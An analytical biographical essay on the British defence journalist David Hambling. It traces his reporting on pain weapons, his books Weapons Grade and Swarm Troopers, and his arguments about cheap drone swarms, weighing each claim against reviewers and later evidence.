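# David Hambling, British journalist of military technology and drones

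## Early reporting and the book Weapons Grade, to 2006

David Hambling is a British freelance journalist who has written about military technology for more than twenty years, and in recent years mostly about drones. He lives in South London. His author's note on AbeBooks, *David Hambling*, lists New Scientist, Aviation Week, Popular Mechanics, Wired, The Economist and The Guardian among the publications he writes for, and National Security Journal's *David Hambling* adds Forbes. His non-fiction books include *Weapons Grade* (2005), on what civilian life owes to military research, and *Swarm Troopers* (2015), on small drones. He has also written several horror stories set in South London.

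Freelance journalists sell individual stories to editors instead of working on staff, so they may write about the same weapon in a science weekly for general readers and later in a trade magazine for engineers and officers. Defence is awkward to cover this way because much of what a reporter wants to know is secret, and much of the rest comes from people with something to sell. Reporters in the field therefore rely on contracts, patents, test reports, and files that officials have to release on request.

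Several terms recur in his work. A small drone is an unmanned aircraft that one person can carry and launch, and it often contains consumer electronics. A large drone, such as the American Reaper, is the size of a light aeroplane and costs tens of millions of dollars. A loitering munition is a drone that circles in search of a target and destroys itself in hitting it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the attack. A Reaper whose crew decides when to fire is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if software flies it. Jamming blocks the radio or satellite signals that a drone needs for control or navigation.

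### First articles

Hambling has a degree in physics. He doesn't seem to have published an account of how he came to write about weapons. In Queen's Book Asylum's *Author Interview with David Hambling*, a long conversation about his fiction, he mentioned defence only as his "other life", the one with "killer drones etc". This section therefore relies on the dates of his articles to trace how he moved into the subject.

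Hambling's early articles are about balloons. The Guardian published his "Not just pie in the sky" in January 2002. *The Secrets of Area 51* (Hambling, 2002), written for the British magazine The Skeptic, attributed flying saucer sightings to secret military balloons. He was responding to Nick Cook, an aerospace journalist at Jane's. Cook had found a 1947 memorandum in which an American general, Nathan Twining, listed the traits of reported flying discs and wrote that the United States could build a piloted craft of that description. Cook took this as a sign of hidden technology. Hambling agreed that the military was hiding something, but thought it was Skyhook, a Navy project that flew plastic balloons more than a hundred feet across. The balloons shone like metal in sunlight and could sag into a saucer shape at lower altitudes.

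His best evidence was the death of Captain Mantell, a fighter pilot who climbed after an unidentified object over Kentucky on 7 January 1948, ran out of oxygen and crashed. Flight records released years later placed a Skyhook balloon in the area that day. Other parts of the case are weaker. Twining's memorandum gave the discs a level speed above 300 knots, and Hambling conceded that balloons in the jetstream did "not quite" reach that. His own figure of 250 miles an hour is about 217 knots, which is well short. To explain the word "piloted", he suggested there might have been a secret manned balloon programme, but he had little evidence for it except some gaps in the numbering of defence projects.

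The article also has a good account of Genetrix, the programme that sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union in 1956. The Americans released about five hundred and got usable photographs from only forty, but those forty covered more than 1.4 million square miles. By chance, a steel rod in the rigging matched the wavelength of a Soviet radar, which made the balloons easy to track.

Hambling wrote about weapons themselves for New Scientist, the British science weekly. SourceWatch's reference page *Enhanced Blast Weapon* lists a March 2004 article of his on fears that terrorists were seeking fuel-air bombs. Other outlets widely picked up his 2005 story, *Maximum pain is aim of new US weapon*, which grew out of a contract between the US Office of Naval Research and the University of Florida. The Sunshine Project, a group that exposes biological weapons research, had found the contract among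 papers released under freedom of information law. Hambling reported that the US military was funding a weapon to inflict excruciating pain on rioters from up to two kilometres away, supposedly without injuring them.

The weapon, the Pulsed Energy Projectile, fires a laser pulse that creates a burst of plasma, or electrically charged gas. As the plasma expands, it gives off an electromagnetic pulse that triggers nerve cells. According to the NZ Herald, the new study had a budget of US$500,000 and was meant to find a pulse that would trigger pain without damaging tissue. Hambling reported in his opening paragraph that pain researchers were furious that work on relieving pain had gone into a weapon, and feared that torturers would use it. Andrew Rice, a consultant in pain medicine in London, told him that the long-term physical and psychological effects were unknown.

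He continued to cover the subject through the summer. *Details of US microwave-weapon tests revealed* (Hambling, 2005) examined the Active Denial System, a microwave beam meant to cause pain without injury by heating the skin. The testers had barred volunteers from wearing glasses or contact lenses, and Hambling questioned how safe the weapon would be against a real crowd, where people might be wearing them. His concern has held up reasonably well. Scientific American's *A pain ray?* (2008) reported that the German physicist Jürgen Altmann had analysed the physics of the beam and thought it could be quite dangerous. In August, *US shoots ahead in stun gun design* (Hambling, 2005) described an American programme to replace the Taser's trailing wires, which limited its range to about seven metres, with wireless shocks over longer distances.

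By November 2005 Hambling was also writing for Defense Tech, a blog run by the American journalist Noah Shachtman. The blog later took sponsorship from the website Military.com, as Gizmodo's *DefenseTech Sells Out* announced. The tone there was blunter. One post, *Marines Quiet About Brutal New Weapon* (2005), was about a thermobaric warhead, which ignites a mixture in the air to produce an unusually destructive shockwave. Boing Boing's *New thermobaric weapon used by Marines in Iraq* (2005) credits the post to Hambling.

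Two weeks later, in *Thermobaric Foes*, Hambling (2005) considered what happens when both sides have thermobaric weapons. Attackers do much better when only they have them, but when everyone does, the advantage shifts towards the defenders and more people die in infantry assaults in cities. He thought an international ban on making and exporting the weapons might have been possible some years earlier but no longer was, which left teaching soldiers what the weapons could do and improving the treatment of casualties. Hambling gives little argument for his underlying judgement that a treaty can do little once a weapon has spread.

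### The argument of Weapons Grade

*Weapons Grade* came out in London in 2005 and in the United States the following spring. It is about spin-offs, the civilian products and industries that grow out of military research. Hambling argued that war and the threat of war have always driven invention, and that military needs and modern business have become more closely tied since 1945. He concluded that current military research is a guide to what people will be buying in a few decades. According to Hachette's description of the book, tomorrow's products "are available now to a very limited clientele" in secret research institutes.

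The historical half is the stronger one, though some examples support it better than others. According to Wonder Book's summary of *Weapons Grade*, laser eye surgery emerged from the military quest for a "death ray". The Pentagon did fund laser research in the late 1950s, partly in hope of a beam weapon. No useful weapon came of it for decades, while lasers became widely used for other purposes. But much of the development that led to laser eye surgery was civilian. It depended on researchers at IBM, who found in 1981 that an ultraviolet laser could cut tissue cleanly without burning the surrounding area.

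The silicon chip fits the thesis differently, because the military's main contribution was as its first customer, the "very limited clientele" of the publisher's phrase. Hambling argued that transistors and chips first helped to build better bombs. Engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the chip at the end of the 1950s, when it cost too much for any ordinary product. Missile designers needed light, reliable electronics and could pay almost any price for them. Their orders, and those of the space programme, kept the factories running until prices fell far enough for everyone else. Hambling told a similar story about aircraft, from airships and propeller planes to the turbofan, in which German, British and American military research around the Second World War sped up the development of the engines that later carried ordinary passengers.

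To his credit, he also covered failures, which complicate the forecasting half of his argument. From 1946 to 1961, the American military tried to build an aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. The shielding needed to protect the crew was a serious problem because of its weight, and long-range missiles were meanwhile taking over the aircraft's intended role. No atomic airliner followed, and rocket planes and atomic ships also failed to produce the civilian industries that had once seemed likely. Someone using the argument of *Weapons Grade* to look for future technology in 1955 would have found the atomic aircraft among the most impressive projects in the laboratories, and would have had no obvious way to tell it apart from the jet engine. Past successes show that military research can produce civilian technology, but to pick the next success, a reader also needs to know how often such projects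 fail and why.

Hambling's survey of laboratory work in 2005 covered airborne robots, hypersonic bombers, explosives built at the nanometre scale, artificial intelligence, millimetre-wave vision for seeing through solid objects, microwave weapons of the kind he had reported on for New Scientist, and "e-bombs", which would disable electronics from a distance. He suggested possible civilian spin-offs from these technologies, including space tourism, magnetic fields that improve people's mood, and new tools for police surveillance and crowd control.

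### The reviews and the funding objection

Reviewers praised Hambling's explanations in *Weapons Grade*. Publishers Weekly called his accounts of complicated devices "lucid, uncondescending", and Lobster found the style "pitched just right for a general audience". But the Publishers Weekly reviewer thought the structure was wearyingly episodic and the book barely touched on moral questions, presenting the military-industrial complex mostly as an "ethically neutral dispenser of fascinatingly nasty devices". This criticism is slightly odd, because in the year the book came out Hambling devoted the opening paragraph of a news report on a pain weapon to its critics. News reporting more or less obliges a journalist to contact opponents, though, and on this evidence Hambling left out more of the objections in his 400-page book, where the choice was his own.

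The most searching review was Physics World's *The might of military research* (2006). Its reviewer began with the bibliography and took it as a bad sign that the first entry was *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, although an alphabetical list that includes Douglas Adams is likely to start with him. The more serious complaint was that military technology is full of secrecy and hype, and without proper references readers cannot check which of Hambling's machines exist, which are plausible and which belong to science fiction. His digressions on UFOs and films made it harder to tell them apart. Publishers Weekly had called the book well researched, which is compatible with this criticism because Hambling could have done the research without citing it properly.

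Physics World's reviewer acknowledged that Hambling tried to avoid the exaggeration common in such books and saw some of the dangers. Hambling warned, for instance, that "less lethal" weapons would appeal to undemocratic regimes and might make them harder to dislodge, and that e-bombs would attract terrorists. But the book gave very little space to possible misuses of computer surveillance and magnetic brain stimulation. The spin-offs were supposed to be the point of the book, but several later chapters gave them only a page or two at the end.

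The reviewer also raised an objection about funding that challenges the book's thesis. Many of the great spin-offs came during and after the Second World War, when defence took a far higher proportion of research funding than it did by 2006. If the military pays for a smaller share of research, the reviewer argued, there is less reason to expect the next generation of civilian technology to come from it. The premise is sound. The American government paid for roughly two-thirds of the country's research and development in the mid-1960s, much of it for defence and space, but less than a third by the time *Weapons Grade* appeared, because private companies had increased their own spending so much.

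The objection undermines Hambling's step from past to future. His forecast requires military laboratories to be a better place to look than the alternatives, which was much more plausible in 1960 than in 2005. The objection doesn't affect his history or rule out any particular spin-off. A falling share is also compatible with a very large budget, and armed forces will still pay for things that no company would fund at an early stage.

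The mobile phone has some origins in military communications research, but the reviewer argued that decades of heavy civilian investment turned it into something people use, and that it is too simple to credit the benefit to whoever paid first. The existence of such benefits also does not show that defence spending is a sensible way to get them, and many defence economists consider it a poor use of public money for that purpose.

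Hambling's own examples now offer a rough test, and they mostly support the reviewer. Private companies, funded largely by private capital, have flown paying passengers to the edge of space since 2021. American regulators cleared magnetic stimulation as a treatment for depression in 2008, but medical physicists in Sheffield had developed the technique in the 1980s. Hambling was right that both products would arrive but, it seems, wrong that they would come from military laboratories.

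Crowd control is the closest fit, since the microwave beam did pass from soldiers towards the police. It then met opposition that neither Hambling's thesis nor the funding objection covers. Smithsonian's *Police Could Soon Get Their Hands on the US Military's Pain Ray* recounts that officials cancelled a test of a portable version in a California prison just before it was due to begin. An official at the National Institute of Justice said they did so because the press and public objected to the potential for abuse, not because of health concerns.

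Airborne robots turned out to matter more than anything else on his list. Small drones largely reversed the path from military to consumer technology that *Weapons Grade* describes. Consumer electronics companies made them cheap, and armies then bought or copied them. Hambling would make this reversal central to *Swarm Troopers*, but he had recognised the potential of drones as weapons earlier. *Weapons Grade* had discussed drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate by simple rules so that one person can direct them all. *Killer Swarms* (Hambling, 2006), an August post on Defense Tech, referred readers back to the book's forecast that these swarms would change warfare as much as precision weapons had.

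## Swarm Troopers and the case for small drones, 2006 to 2017

In his August 2006 post "Killer Swarms", Hambling expected drone swarms "sooner rather than later" and wrote that there were "no technological barriers, just cultural ones". His evidence was laboratory robots and one promising aircraft, the KillerBee. The American company iRobot had built robots that could search an area together without central direction. Owen Holland, a British roboticist, was flying miniature helicopters indoors and linking their computers into a single machine. The KillerBee was a flying wing less than seven feet across. KillerBees stacked together, so one aeroplane could carry many and release them at once to overwhelm a target's defences.

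Hambling was wrong about the technology, or at least early by about nine years. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, looked back at the period in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were attempting drone swarms in 2006, but each experiment took weeks to plan and relied on a computer on the ground because the drones couldn't process enough data themselves. Limited onboard processing remained the main obstacle until about 2015. Sceptics were also wrong. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control at most five vehicles, even with perfect software, but by 2015 researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School were controlling fifty drones from one ground station.

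Hambling later wrote in *Swarm Troopers* that smartphone sales went from zero in 2006 to more than a billion in 2013, though the zero leaves out earlier smartphones such as the BlackBerry. Small drones needed the light, cheap processors and cameras that came out of that boom, so there had been a technological barrier in 2006 after all.

### The argument of Swarm Troopers

Hambling self-published *Swarm Troopers: How Small Drones Will Conquer the World* in December 2015 (Hambling, 2015). He argued that large numbers of small drones would be more formidable than the few large drones then in service, because consumer electronics keep getting cheaper and better while military aircraft keep getting more expensive.

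*Swarm Troopers* still argues that military culture is a barrier to drones. It opens with a history of drones that armed forces tried and dropped. Isegoria's blog post *Nobody wants them when the war is over* (2023), one of a series of extracts from the book, reproduces much of this history. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry flew a radio-controlled target plane against the Mediterranean fleet for more than two hours, and the fleet's gunners failed to damage it. The Royal Navy responded by improving its air defences and buying more drones to shoot at. According to Hambling, nobody concluded that an unmanned aircraft might make a good weapon.

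Other episodes fit Hambling's account of prejudice against drones less well. At a British demonstration in 1917, one prototype flying bomb crashed on take-off and the next flew straight at the watching generals, who had reason enough to lose interest without any prejudice. Hambling partly concedes this. He compared the opponents of drones to cavalry officers who distrusted early motor vehicles, and he thought those officers had judged rationally on the evidence they had.

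Hambling cited Augustine's law on the rising price of aircraft. Norman Augustine, a former Under Secretary of the US Army who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, published a set of half-joking "laws" of defence procurement in 1984. Law 16 holds that the cost of military aircraft rises exponentially from one generation to the next. Augustine calculated that by 2054 the entire American defence budget would buy a single aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

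Hambling checked the law against the prices of real fighters in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *The cost of each new generation of military aircraft rises exponentially* (2024). In 2014 dollars, a P-51 Mustang cost $655,000 in 1945. The F-100 of the 1950s cost about $6 million, the F-4 Phantom $18 million and the F-15, which entered service in the 1970s, $45 million. The price rose nearly seventyfold in about thirty years, doubling every five years.

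The increases get smaller, though. The F-100 cost nine times as much as the Mustang, but the F-15 only two and a half times as much as the Phantom. Publicity for the book in Vigilance Security Magazine priced the new F-35 at well over $100 million, two or three times the price of an F-15 forty years earlier. At the old rate of doubling, it would have cost more than $11 billion. Hambling called the law "remarkably accurate", which is fair up to the 1970s but generous afterwards. His argument doesn't depend on exponential growth, only on fighters staying very expensive, as they have.

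The F-16 is a more useful example for him. The Air Force wanted a cheap fighter to fill out its fleet, then added capabilities until it cost $22 million. The Navy planned to pay $5 million for the F-18 and ended up paying around $29 million. Choosing a smaller aircraft did not keep the price down, because the same institution was still writing the specification. Small drones carry the same risk. Hambling (2016) reported in *How Islamic State is using consumer drones* that the British Army's Black Hornet miniature drones cost around $100,000 each.

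The other half of Hambling's argument is about electronics. Isegoria's *A drone is simply a smartphone with wings* (2023) includes his arithmetic. He assumes that each generation of electronics doubles performance. Commercial firms release a generation every two years, while the military takes six because of testing, certification and political delays. A military device that starts out four times as powerful as its commercial rival is level with it after six years, because the commercial product has doubled three times and the military one once. After twelve years the commercial product has doubled six times and the military one twice, so the military device is a quarter as powerful.

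The calculation holds for processors, memory and camera pixels. But batteries, which determine how long a small drone can fly, improve by only a few per cent a year.

Hambling concluded that a drone is in effect a "smartphone with wings", and that the wings add little to the price. A phone already contains a processor, a camera, satellite navigation, radios and motion sensors, which is most of what a small drone needs. Cheap electronics also made the quadcopter possible, which is simpler than a helicopter. A quadcopter steers by changing only the speed of its four rotors, so it needs electronics to keep it stable but not the delicate mechanism that changes the angle of a helicopter's blades, as Hambling explained in Isegoria's *A helicopter is necessarily a complex, delicate, and expensive piece of equipment* (2024).

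His best example was the Razor. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, designed it in 2012 with the University of Virginia. They 3-D printed a small fixed-wing aircraft and used a smartphone as its computer, camera and navigation system. Drone Wars UK's *Book Review* (2017) highlighted its $2,000 price and the claim of "90% of the capability at 10% of the cost".

The missing tenth may matter a good deal. The Raven, a hand-launched American drone, cost about $34,000, and Hambling wrote in a passage on Isegoria that its sensors, especially the thermal camera, pushed up the price. An ordinary phone has no thermal camera, so a soldier with a Razor would see much less at night than one with a Raven.

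This reverses the direction of *Weapons Grade*, in which military research led to civilian products. Physics World's reviewer had objected to that book because the military now paid for a much smaller share of research. In *Swarm Troopers*, Hambling effectively started from that objection, since phone companies were spending billions of dollars a year on components that drone makers could buy. The reversal is only partial, because GPS, which phones and drones use to find their location, is an American military system.

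Low prices matter because they let a force buy more drones. Hambling described American exercises that showed the F-15 was only slightly better in a dogfight than the small, cheap fighters the Russians flew. In a war, the F-15s would have shot down many of these fighters at long range, but the survivors would then have overwhelmed the F-15s. He expected small drones to overwhelm air defences in the same way. If a ship carries fifty missiles and each one destroys a drone, the fifty-first drone still gets through. He called a swarm in the air a "flying minefield" and thought it could neutralise an airbase or an aircraft carrier.

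This reasoning is strongest against defences that use one expensive shot per drone. A jammer can affect every drone within range at once. The publicity text still described a swarm as "impossible to stop with current weapons" and said jamming was unlikely to work. A year later Hambling reported on an American jammer, the Battelle DroneDefender, that made a drone shut down and land. His answer to jamming was to program the route in advance and let onboard software do the rest, so that the drone needs no radio link. But if that software also chooses and attacks the target, the drone is an autonomous weapon, which raises all the usual objections to such weapons.

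### How a swarm works

One person cannot fly a thousand drones by hand, so the argument depends on swarm software. Its basic idea comes from animation. In 1986 the American programmer Craig Reynolds wrote a simulation of a flock of birds using three rules, which he explains in Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics*. Each bird steers away from any neighbour that gets too close, heads roughly the same way as the birds around it, and turns inwards if it is at the edge. Reynolds wasn't sure that this would be enough, but it produced a convincing flock with no leader.

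A drone can follow the same rules by checking the position and heading of its neighbours many times a second and making a small correction each time. It needs to track only the few drones near it, so its workload hardly grows as the group gets larger. If one drone crashes, the others close the gap, because no rule refers to any particular drone. The operator gives orders to the group as a whole.

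In the 2006 post, Hambling called a group that only flies in formation a "flock". He reserved "swarm" for a group whose members also communicate and so can divide up a task, such as searching a field. He called this communication "stigmergy", though biologists use the word more narrowly, for signals that animals leave in their surroundings, like the scent trails of ants.

Hambling also distinguishes swarms from drone light shows, in which a central controller directs every aircraft and the drones don't respond to each other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has made the same point about the display at the 2018 Winter Olympics and about an Indian military demonstration that passed for a swarm. The number of drones in a light show is therefore poor evidence of what a military swarm could do. Hambling's own marketing was less careful, with a later blurb for *Swarm Troopers* claiming that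 a single operator could already fly thousands of drones together. That was true of light shows, but Tollast's figure for 2026 is a hundred.

Perdix, the book's main example of a real swarm, came from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. MIT students designed the original aircraft, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory modified it for military use, according to Defense One's *DoD ramps micro-drones after successful 'swarm' test* (2017). In October 2016, ten months after the book came out, three Navy jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The Department of Defense announced that the drones had made collective decisions, adapted their formation and "healed" it when it was broken. William Roper, who ran the office, called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain", according to Naval Today's *US Navy F/A-18s release drone swarms in technology demonstration*.

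The test was good evidence for Hambling's view that swarming was close, but weaker evidence for his account of what swarms would do in war. A swarm attacking an airbase would also have to find its targets and divide them among its drones while the defenders jammed it and shot at it.

### What one Reaper would buy

Hambling put the cost argument most simply in 2020, when he said that a Reaper costs $20 million to $30 million and a consumer drone a few hundred dollars, so the price of one Reaper would buy tens of thousands of small drones. His arithmetic is correct, but the number depends heavily on which small drone the buyer chooses.

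| Small drone | Price each | Number for $20 million | Number for $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic consumer drone | $500 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| DJI Phantom, a better consumer drone | $1,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Razor | $2,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Raven | $34,000 | about 590 | about 880 |
| Black Hornet | $100,000 | 200 | 300 |

For the price of a Reaper, an army can buy hundreds of drones from its usual suppliers, or tens of thousands if it is willing to use consumer products. The comparison also leaves out running costs, which makes the Reaper look cheaper than it is. In the book, Hambling put the Reaper's running costs at about $4,000 an hour, so a ten-hour flight costs more than a Raven.

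Range is the most serious omission. A Reaper can fly more than a thousand miles and circle for most of a day while its crew sits on another continent. A Phantom flies for half an hour at most and sends video back from about two miles. Keeping one over the same spot for 24 hours takes at least 48 flights, with the operators close by throughout. Hambling addressed this in *Swarm Troopers*. According to a detailed reader's review on the shopping site Desertcart, his solutions include sending drones in relays, using solar cells, recharging from power lines and perching on roofs.

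Perching is a sensible way to watch a place for a long time, but the drone still has to get there. Solar power may suit a light fixed-wing drone in good weather, but a quadcopter uses far more energy to stay up and has almost no surface for solar cells. Hambling went well beyond his evidence when he said in the publicity text that drones launched from the Middle East might threaten central London within a few years. The flight is more than 3,000 kilometres, and the Raven could stay up for about an hour.

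He had a better answer on payload. A Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and a consumer drone a few hundred grams, but a drone that flies up to its target needs a much smaller charge than a bomb that might land several metres away. This works against people, vehicles, radars and parked aircraft, but it could not demolish a large bridge.

Hambling's answer to the need for operators was swarm software, which would let 400 people direct 40,000 drones, a hundred each. Tollast points out that every operator in Ukraine also depends on drivers, technicians and communications specialists, so the real number of people would be several times higher. The harder problem is that a $500 consumer drone doesn't come with military swarm software, or with the sensors and processors to run it. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist, made this objection in RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*,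 arguing that drones able to identify individuals, communicate with each other and navigate a city would be "very expensive". If he is right, drones that one person could direct as a swarm would cost more than the price in the top row of the table.

This objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Tollast writes that the chips and cameras for autonomous navigation have become cheap enough for armies to use up like ammunition. Hambling had based the book on this price trend.

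The remaining omission is that many small drones don't come back, whereas an air force expects to fly a Reaper for years. Hambling's answer was to treat small drones as disposable, and the arithmetic supports him. Upadhyay, in *'Swarm Troopers' by David Hambling*, a review for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, cites reports that close to 10,000 drones a month were lost in the war in Ukraine. At $500 per drone, the price of one Reaper would pay to replace four to six months of those losses.

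### Islamic State and the Marines

Islamic State's use of small drones was an early test of Hambling's argument. In a December 2016 article for BBC Future, he wrote that the group began using off-the-shelf drones in 2014, first to film propaganda and then to scout targets, guide truck bombs and correct mortar fire. By 2016 it was also fitting some with explosives. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, had found a workshop in Ramadi where the group was building its own drones from wood, Styrofoam and imported electronics.

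The article supports the first half of *Swarm Troopers* well. For under $1,000, an armed group with no air force could get the aerial view that the British Army was buying for $100,000. Hambling wrote that the spread of drones had "largely caught the military by surprise", and he concluded that armies should buy commercial parts too. But the group flew its drones singly, each with its own pilot, so the case provides little evidence about swarms. Hambling also reported that the drones had caused few casualties so far and that their small payloads limited the threat. In the best-known attack, in October 2016, a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers after Kurdish forces had brought the drone down, according to CTC Perspectives' *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*.

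The attacks soon became more frequent. Waters (2018), in *Killer toys*, counted more than 200 in the material that Islamic State published during 2017. The group chose what to publish, so the count is a better guide to how often it used drones than to how well they worked. Iraqi army units also flew consumer drones over Mosul, so the insurgents were not the only ones to benefit from the technology.

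The book had some influence on the American response. In 2016 Jonathan Gillis, a sergeant in the US Marine Corps, picked it up in an airport, read it on the flight and contacted MITRE about the Razor. According to MITRE's *Nibbler Drone Is an Advanced Manufacturing "Flagship" for Marines*, a Marine captain funded a small project that November, and within a month MITRE had delivered a 3-D printed surveillance quadcopter called the Nibbler. The Marines asked for 72 more, and MITRE taught them to build the aircraft themselves. The number of drones was small, but the project suggests that the cultural barrier was lower than Hambling had feared, at least among junior officers with some funding.

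### The reviews

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, reviewed *Swarm Troopers* in October 2017. The reviewer found Hambling convincing on the cost of small drones and their potential to disrupt conventional forces, and thought military planners buying F-35s and submarines should take the risk seriously. The reviewer also criticised the missing index, the number of acronyms, the careless proofreading and the "sometimes haphazard" referencing. Physics World had made a similar complaint about the references in *Weapons Grade*, and ten years later Hambling had no publisher's editor to ask for better ones.

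In *Review: "Swarm Troopers" by David Hambling* (2016), a blogger gave the book three stars out of five. The blogger was happier with its sources than with its argument, which seemed one-sided, and wrote that the military was either stupidly ignoring the problem or not telling Hambling about its solutions. Hambling replied in the comments that huge programmes like the F-35 are hard to stop once under way, and that he did not believe anyone was hiding a "silver bullet". He also said he had corrected all the typing errors he knew of.

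Drone Wars UK's most important criticism was that Hambling gave only one short paragraph to the possibility of outlawing autonomous drones. Such brief treatment is hard to excuse in a book from December 2015. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in July 2015 more than a thousand artificial intelligence researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban.

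The Desertcart reviewer gives a likely reason for the neglect: arms control seems hopeless when anyone can buy most of the technology commercially. Hambling took a similar view of thermobaric weapons in 2005. This is a good argument against trying to keep small drones out of people's hands, but a weaker one against banning a particular use of them, because the chemical weapons treaty also covers substances that ordinary factories make, and most governments have kept to it.

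## Mass-casualty swarms and the Libya drone report, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva published *Change in the air*, Hambling's briefing paper on armed drones for arms control diplomats. A year earlier, Drone Wars UK had complained that his *Swarm Troopers* had almost nothing on outlawing autonomous drones. Hambling (2018) argued that small armed drones were already widespread among states and armed groups, and that they were gaining autonomy at low cost. He thought drones would gradually take over much of the work of manned combat aircraft without replacing them directly, a more modest prediction than the subtitle of *Swarm Troopers*, in which small drones "conquer the world".

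He had also refined his view of military culture. Air forces had accepted unmanned decoys since the 1950s because decoys protected pilots instead of replacing them. Planners then realised that a decoy was as likely to survive as the aircraft it protected, so it might as well carry a warhead. Hambling expected armed drones to enter air forces by the same route. This view explains why officers accepted some unmanned aircraft, which the prejudice he described in 2015 does not.

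Hambling's best evidence that small armed drones had spread came from Iraq and Syria. Islamic State's drones were hard to shoot down over Mosul even though the Americans controlled the air, and the attacks stopped only when radio jammers arrived. The Iraqi Federal Police began arming quadcopters after facing them. In January 2018, unknown attackers sent 13 small drones against Russian forces in Syria, and Russia claimed to have shot down or jammed them all. The American analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, called this attack "drones en masse" rather than a swarm because the drones did not communicate with each other.

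Hambling was less careful about Yemen, where Houthi forces claimed to have attacked with swarming drones. The coalition fighting them denied it, and his source was South Front, a website that the US Treasury later sanctioned for spreading Russian disinformation. He still suggested that armed groups might already be using crude swarm tactics.

The paper also has two tables of record swarm sizes. The first shows the military record rising from 30 drones in April 2015 to 200 in April 2018, when a Chinese state company set the latest record. The second lists records for civilian quadcopters, up to 2,018, but those drones were performing light shows, so only the first table is evidence of progress in swarming.

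On autonomy, he pointed to consumer drones. One could follow a moving person around obstacles without a pilot, and a $99 quadcopter contained a chip for running neural networks. He concluded that the technical potential for fully autonomous armed drones "now exists and is proliferating". He also cited an Australian drone that recognised sharks about 90% of the time, compared with 30% for human observers. Sharks are easier to identify than combatants, though, because they don't try to disguise themselves. Kallenborn pointed out that an autonomous weapon would have to tell a rifle from a rake, and then work out whether the person with the rifle was a soldier or a farmer.

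### Ten thousand drones, ten thousand deaths

In the paper, Hambling was cautious about calling swarms weapons of mass destruction. He attributed the idea to "some commentators" and cited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt people. Hambling himself wrote that a large swarm could cause massive civilian casualties and that the technical problems of running one "appear surmountable".

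He was bolder in an interview in late 2020, saying that a swarm of 10,000 drones can kill 10,000 people if each drone carries an explosive and kills one person. He called this "vastly more destructive than anything else in the inventory". That is plainly wrong if the inventory includes nuclear weapons, since Kallenborn's figures for Hiroshima add up to between 90,000 and 146,000 deaths.

The sum assumes that every drone works, gets past any defences and kills a different person. Choussat (2026), who revived the argument that drones could become weapons of mass destruction, writes that 75% of some types never reach their targets. At that rate, 10,000 drones would kill at most 2,500 people, on Hambling's assumption of one death each. But a single explosion in a crowd could kill several people, so Hambling's figure isn't strictly an upper limit.

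Even 1,000 deaths would be a massacre, and an attacker could in principle make up for a low hit rate by sending more drones. The argument therefore holds even if hit rates are quite low, but it depends on someone being able to operate a swarm of that size.

Hambling wrote that preparing a thousand drones for launch is "not a trivial task" and that people who warn of slaughterbots often understate the difficulty. His reason for optimism was the Kilobot, a tiny robot that Harvard researchers designed so that they could program and charge a thousand at once. But Kilobots move around on a table and carry no weapons, so they are weak evidence about armed aircraft. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has argued that making drones small and cheap limits their energy, processing power and sensors, which makes a useful swarm hard to build. The US military used only two weapons in its December 2020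 swarming test, part of a programme called Golden Horde.

On proliferation, Hambling worried that inspectors would find a drone factory harder to spot than a missile or warship factory, because it would look like any other electronics plant. In the interview he went further and said that "anyone can develop a drone swarm". This was premature, since Kallenborn had found no armed group known to have developed one and no commercial software that let drones coordinate among themselves. But Hambling mentioned an Israeli company that had just launched such software for surveys and rescue work, so the lack of commercial software may already have been ending.

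He also suggested that swarms could do much more damage by starting fires or attacking industry than by killing people. He cited the September 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, which he attributed to about twenty "garage built" Houthi drones with a lot of Iranian help. UN experts on Yemen had already concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis did not launch that attack. Abqaiq shows that a few drones can shut down a major plant despite modern air defences, but it is poor evidence that a group without state backing could do the same.

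### Defence and legal control

In the 2018 paper, Hambling discussed defences in more detail than the publicity for *Swarm Troopers* had, but he still gave attackers the benefit of the doubt. Another writer had suggested that computer-controlled anti-aircraft guns would easily destroy a swarm. Hambling replied that such a defence would have to be "100 per cent effective", because one drone that got through might damage a gun and cause the defence to collapse rapidly. This is too strong, since a defender with twenty guns can lose one and keep firing the other nineteen. His better reply was that the guns are expensive, so they could protect only the most important places, and the swarm could attack something else.

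By late 2020 Hambling accepted that jamming was cheap and worked well against consumer drones, though less well against military ones. He thought lasers were accurate but might not shoot drones down quickly enough. Microwave weapons had done well in tests, but they might damage the defender's own electronics, and nobody knew how easily drones could be shielded against them. The remaining option was a swarm of interceptors. The side whose drones better anticipated the other's moves would then win, so he expected a "software race between attack and defense".

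If that is right, the casualty calculation cannot be a forecast, because the hit rate would depend on who was ahead at the time. Kallenborn drew a similar conclusion about deterrence. A government that threatens retaliation needs a weapon that will reliably get through, and he thought swarms were much worse for this than nuclear weapons because many kinds of defence could be used against them.

Kallenborn nevertheless argued that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction. In his study, published by a US Air Force research centre in May 2020, he limited the category to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous, which excludes those whose operators choose the targets. He reasoned that these swarms could kill on a large enough scale and could not adequately distinguish civilians from soldiers, a failing they would share with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

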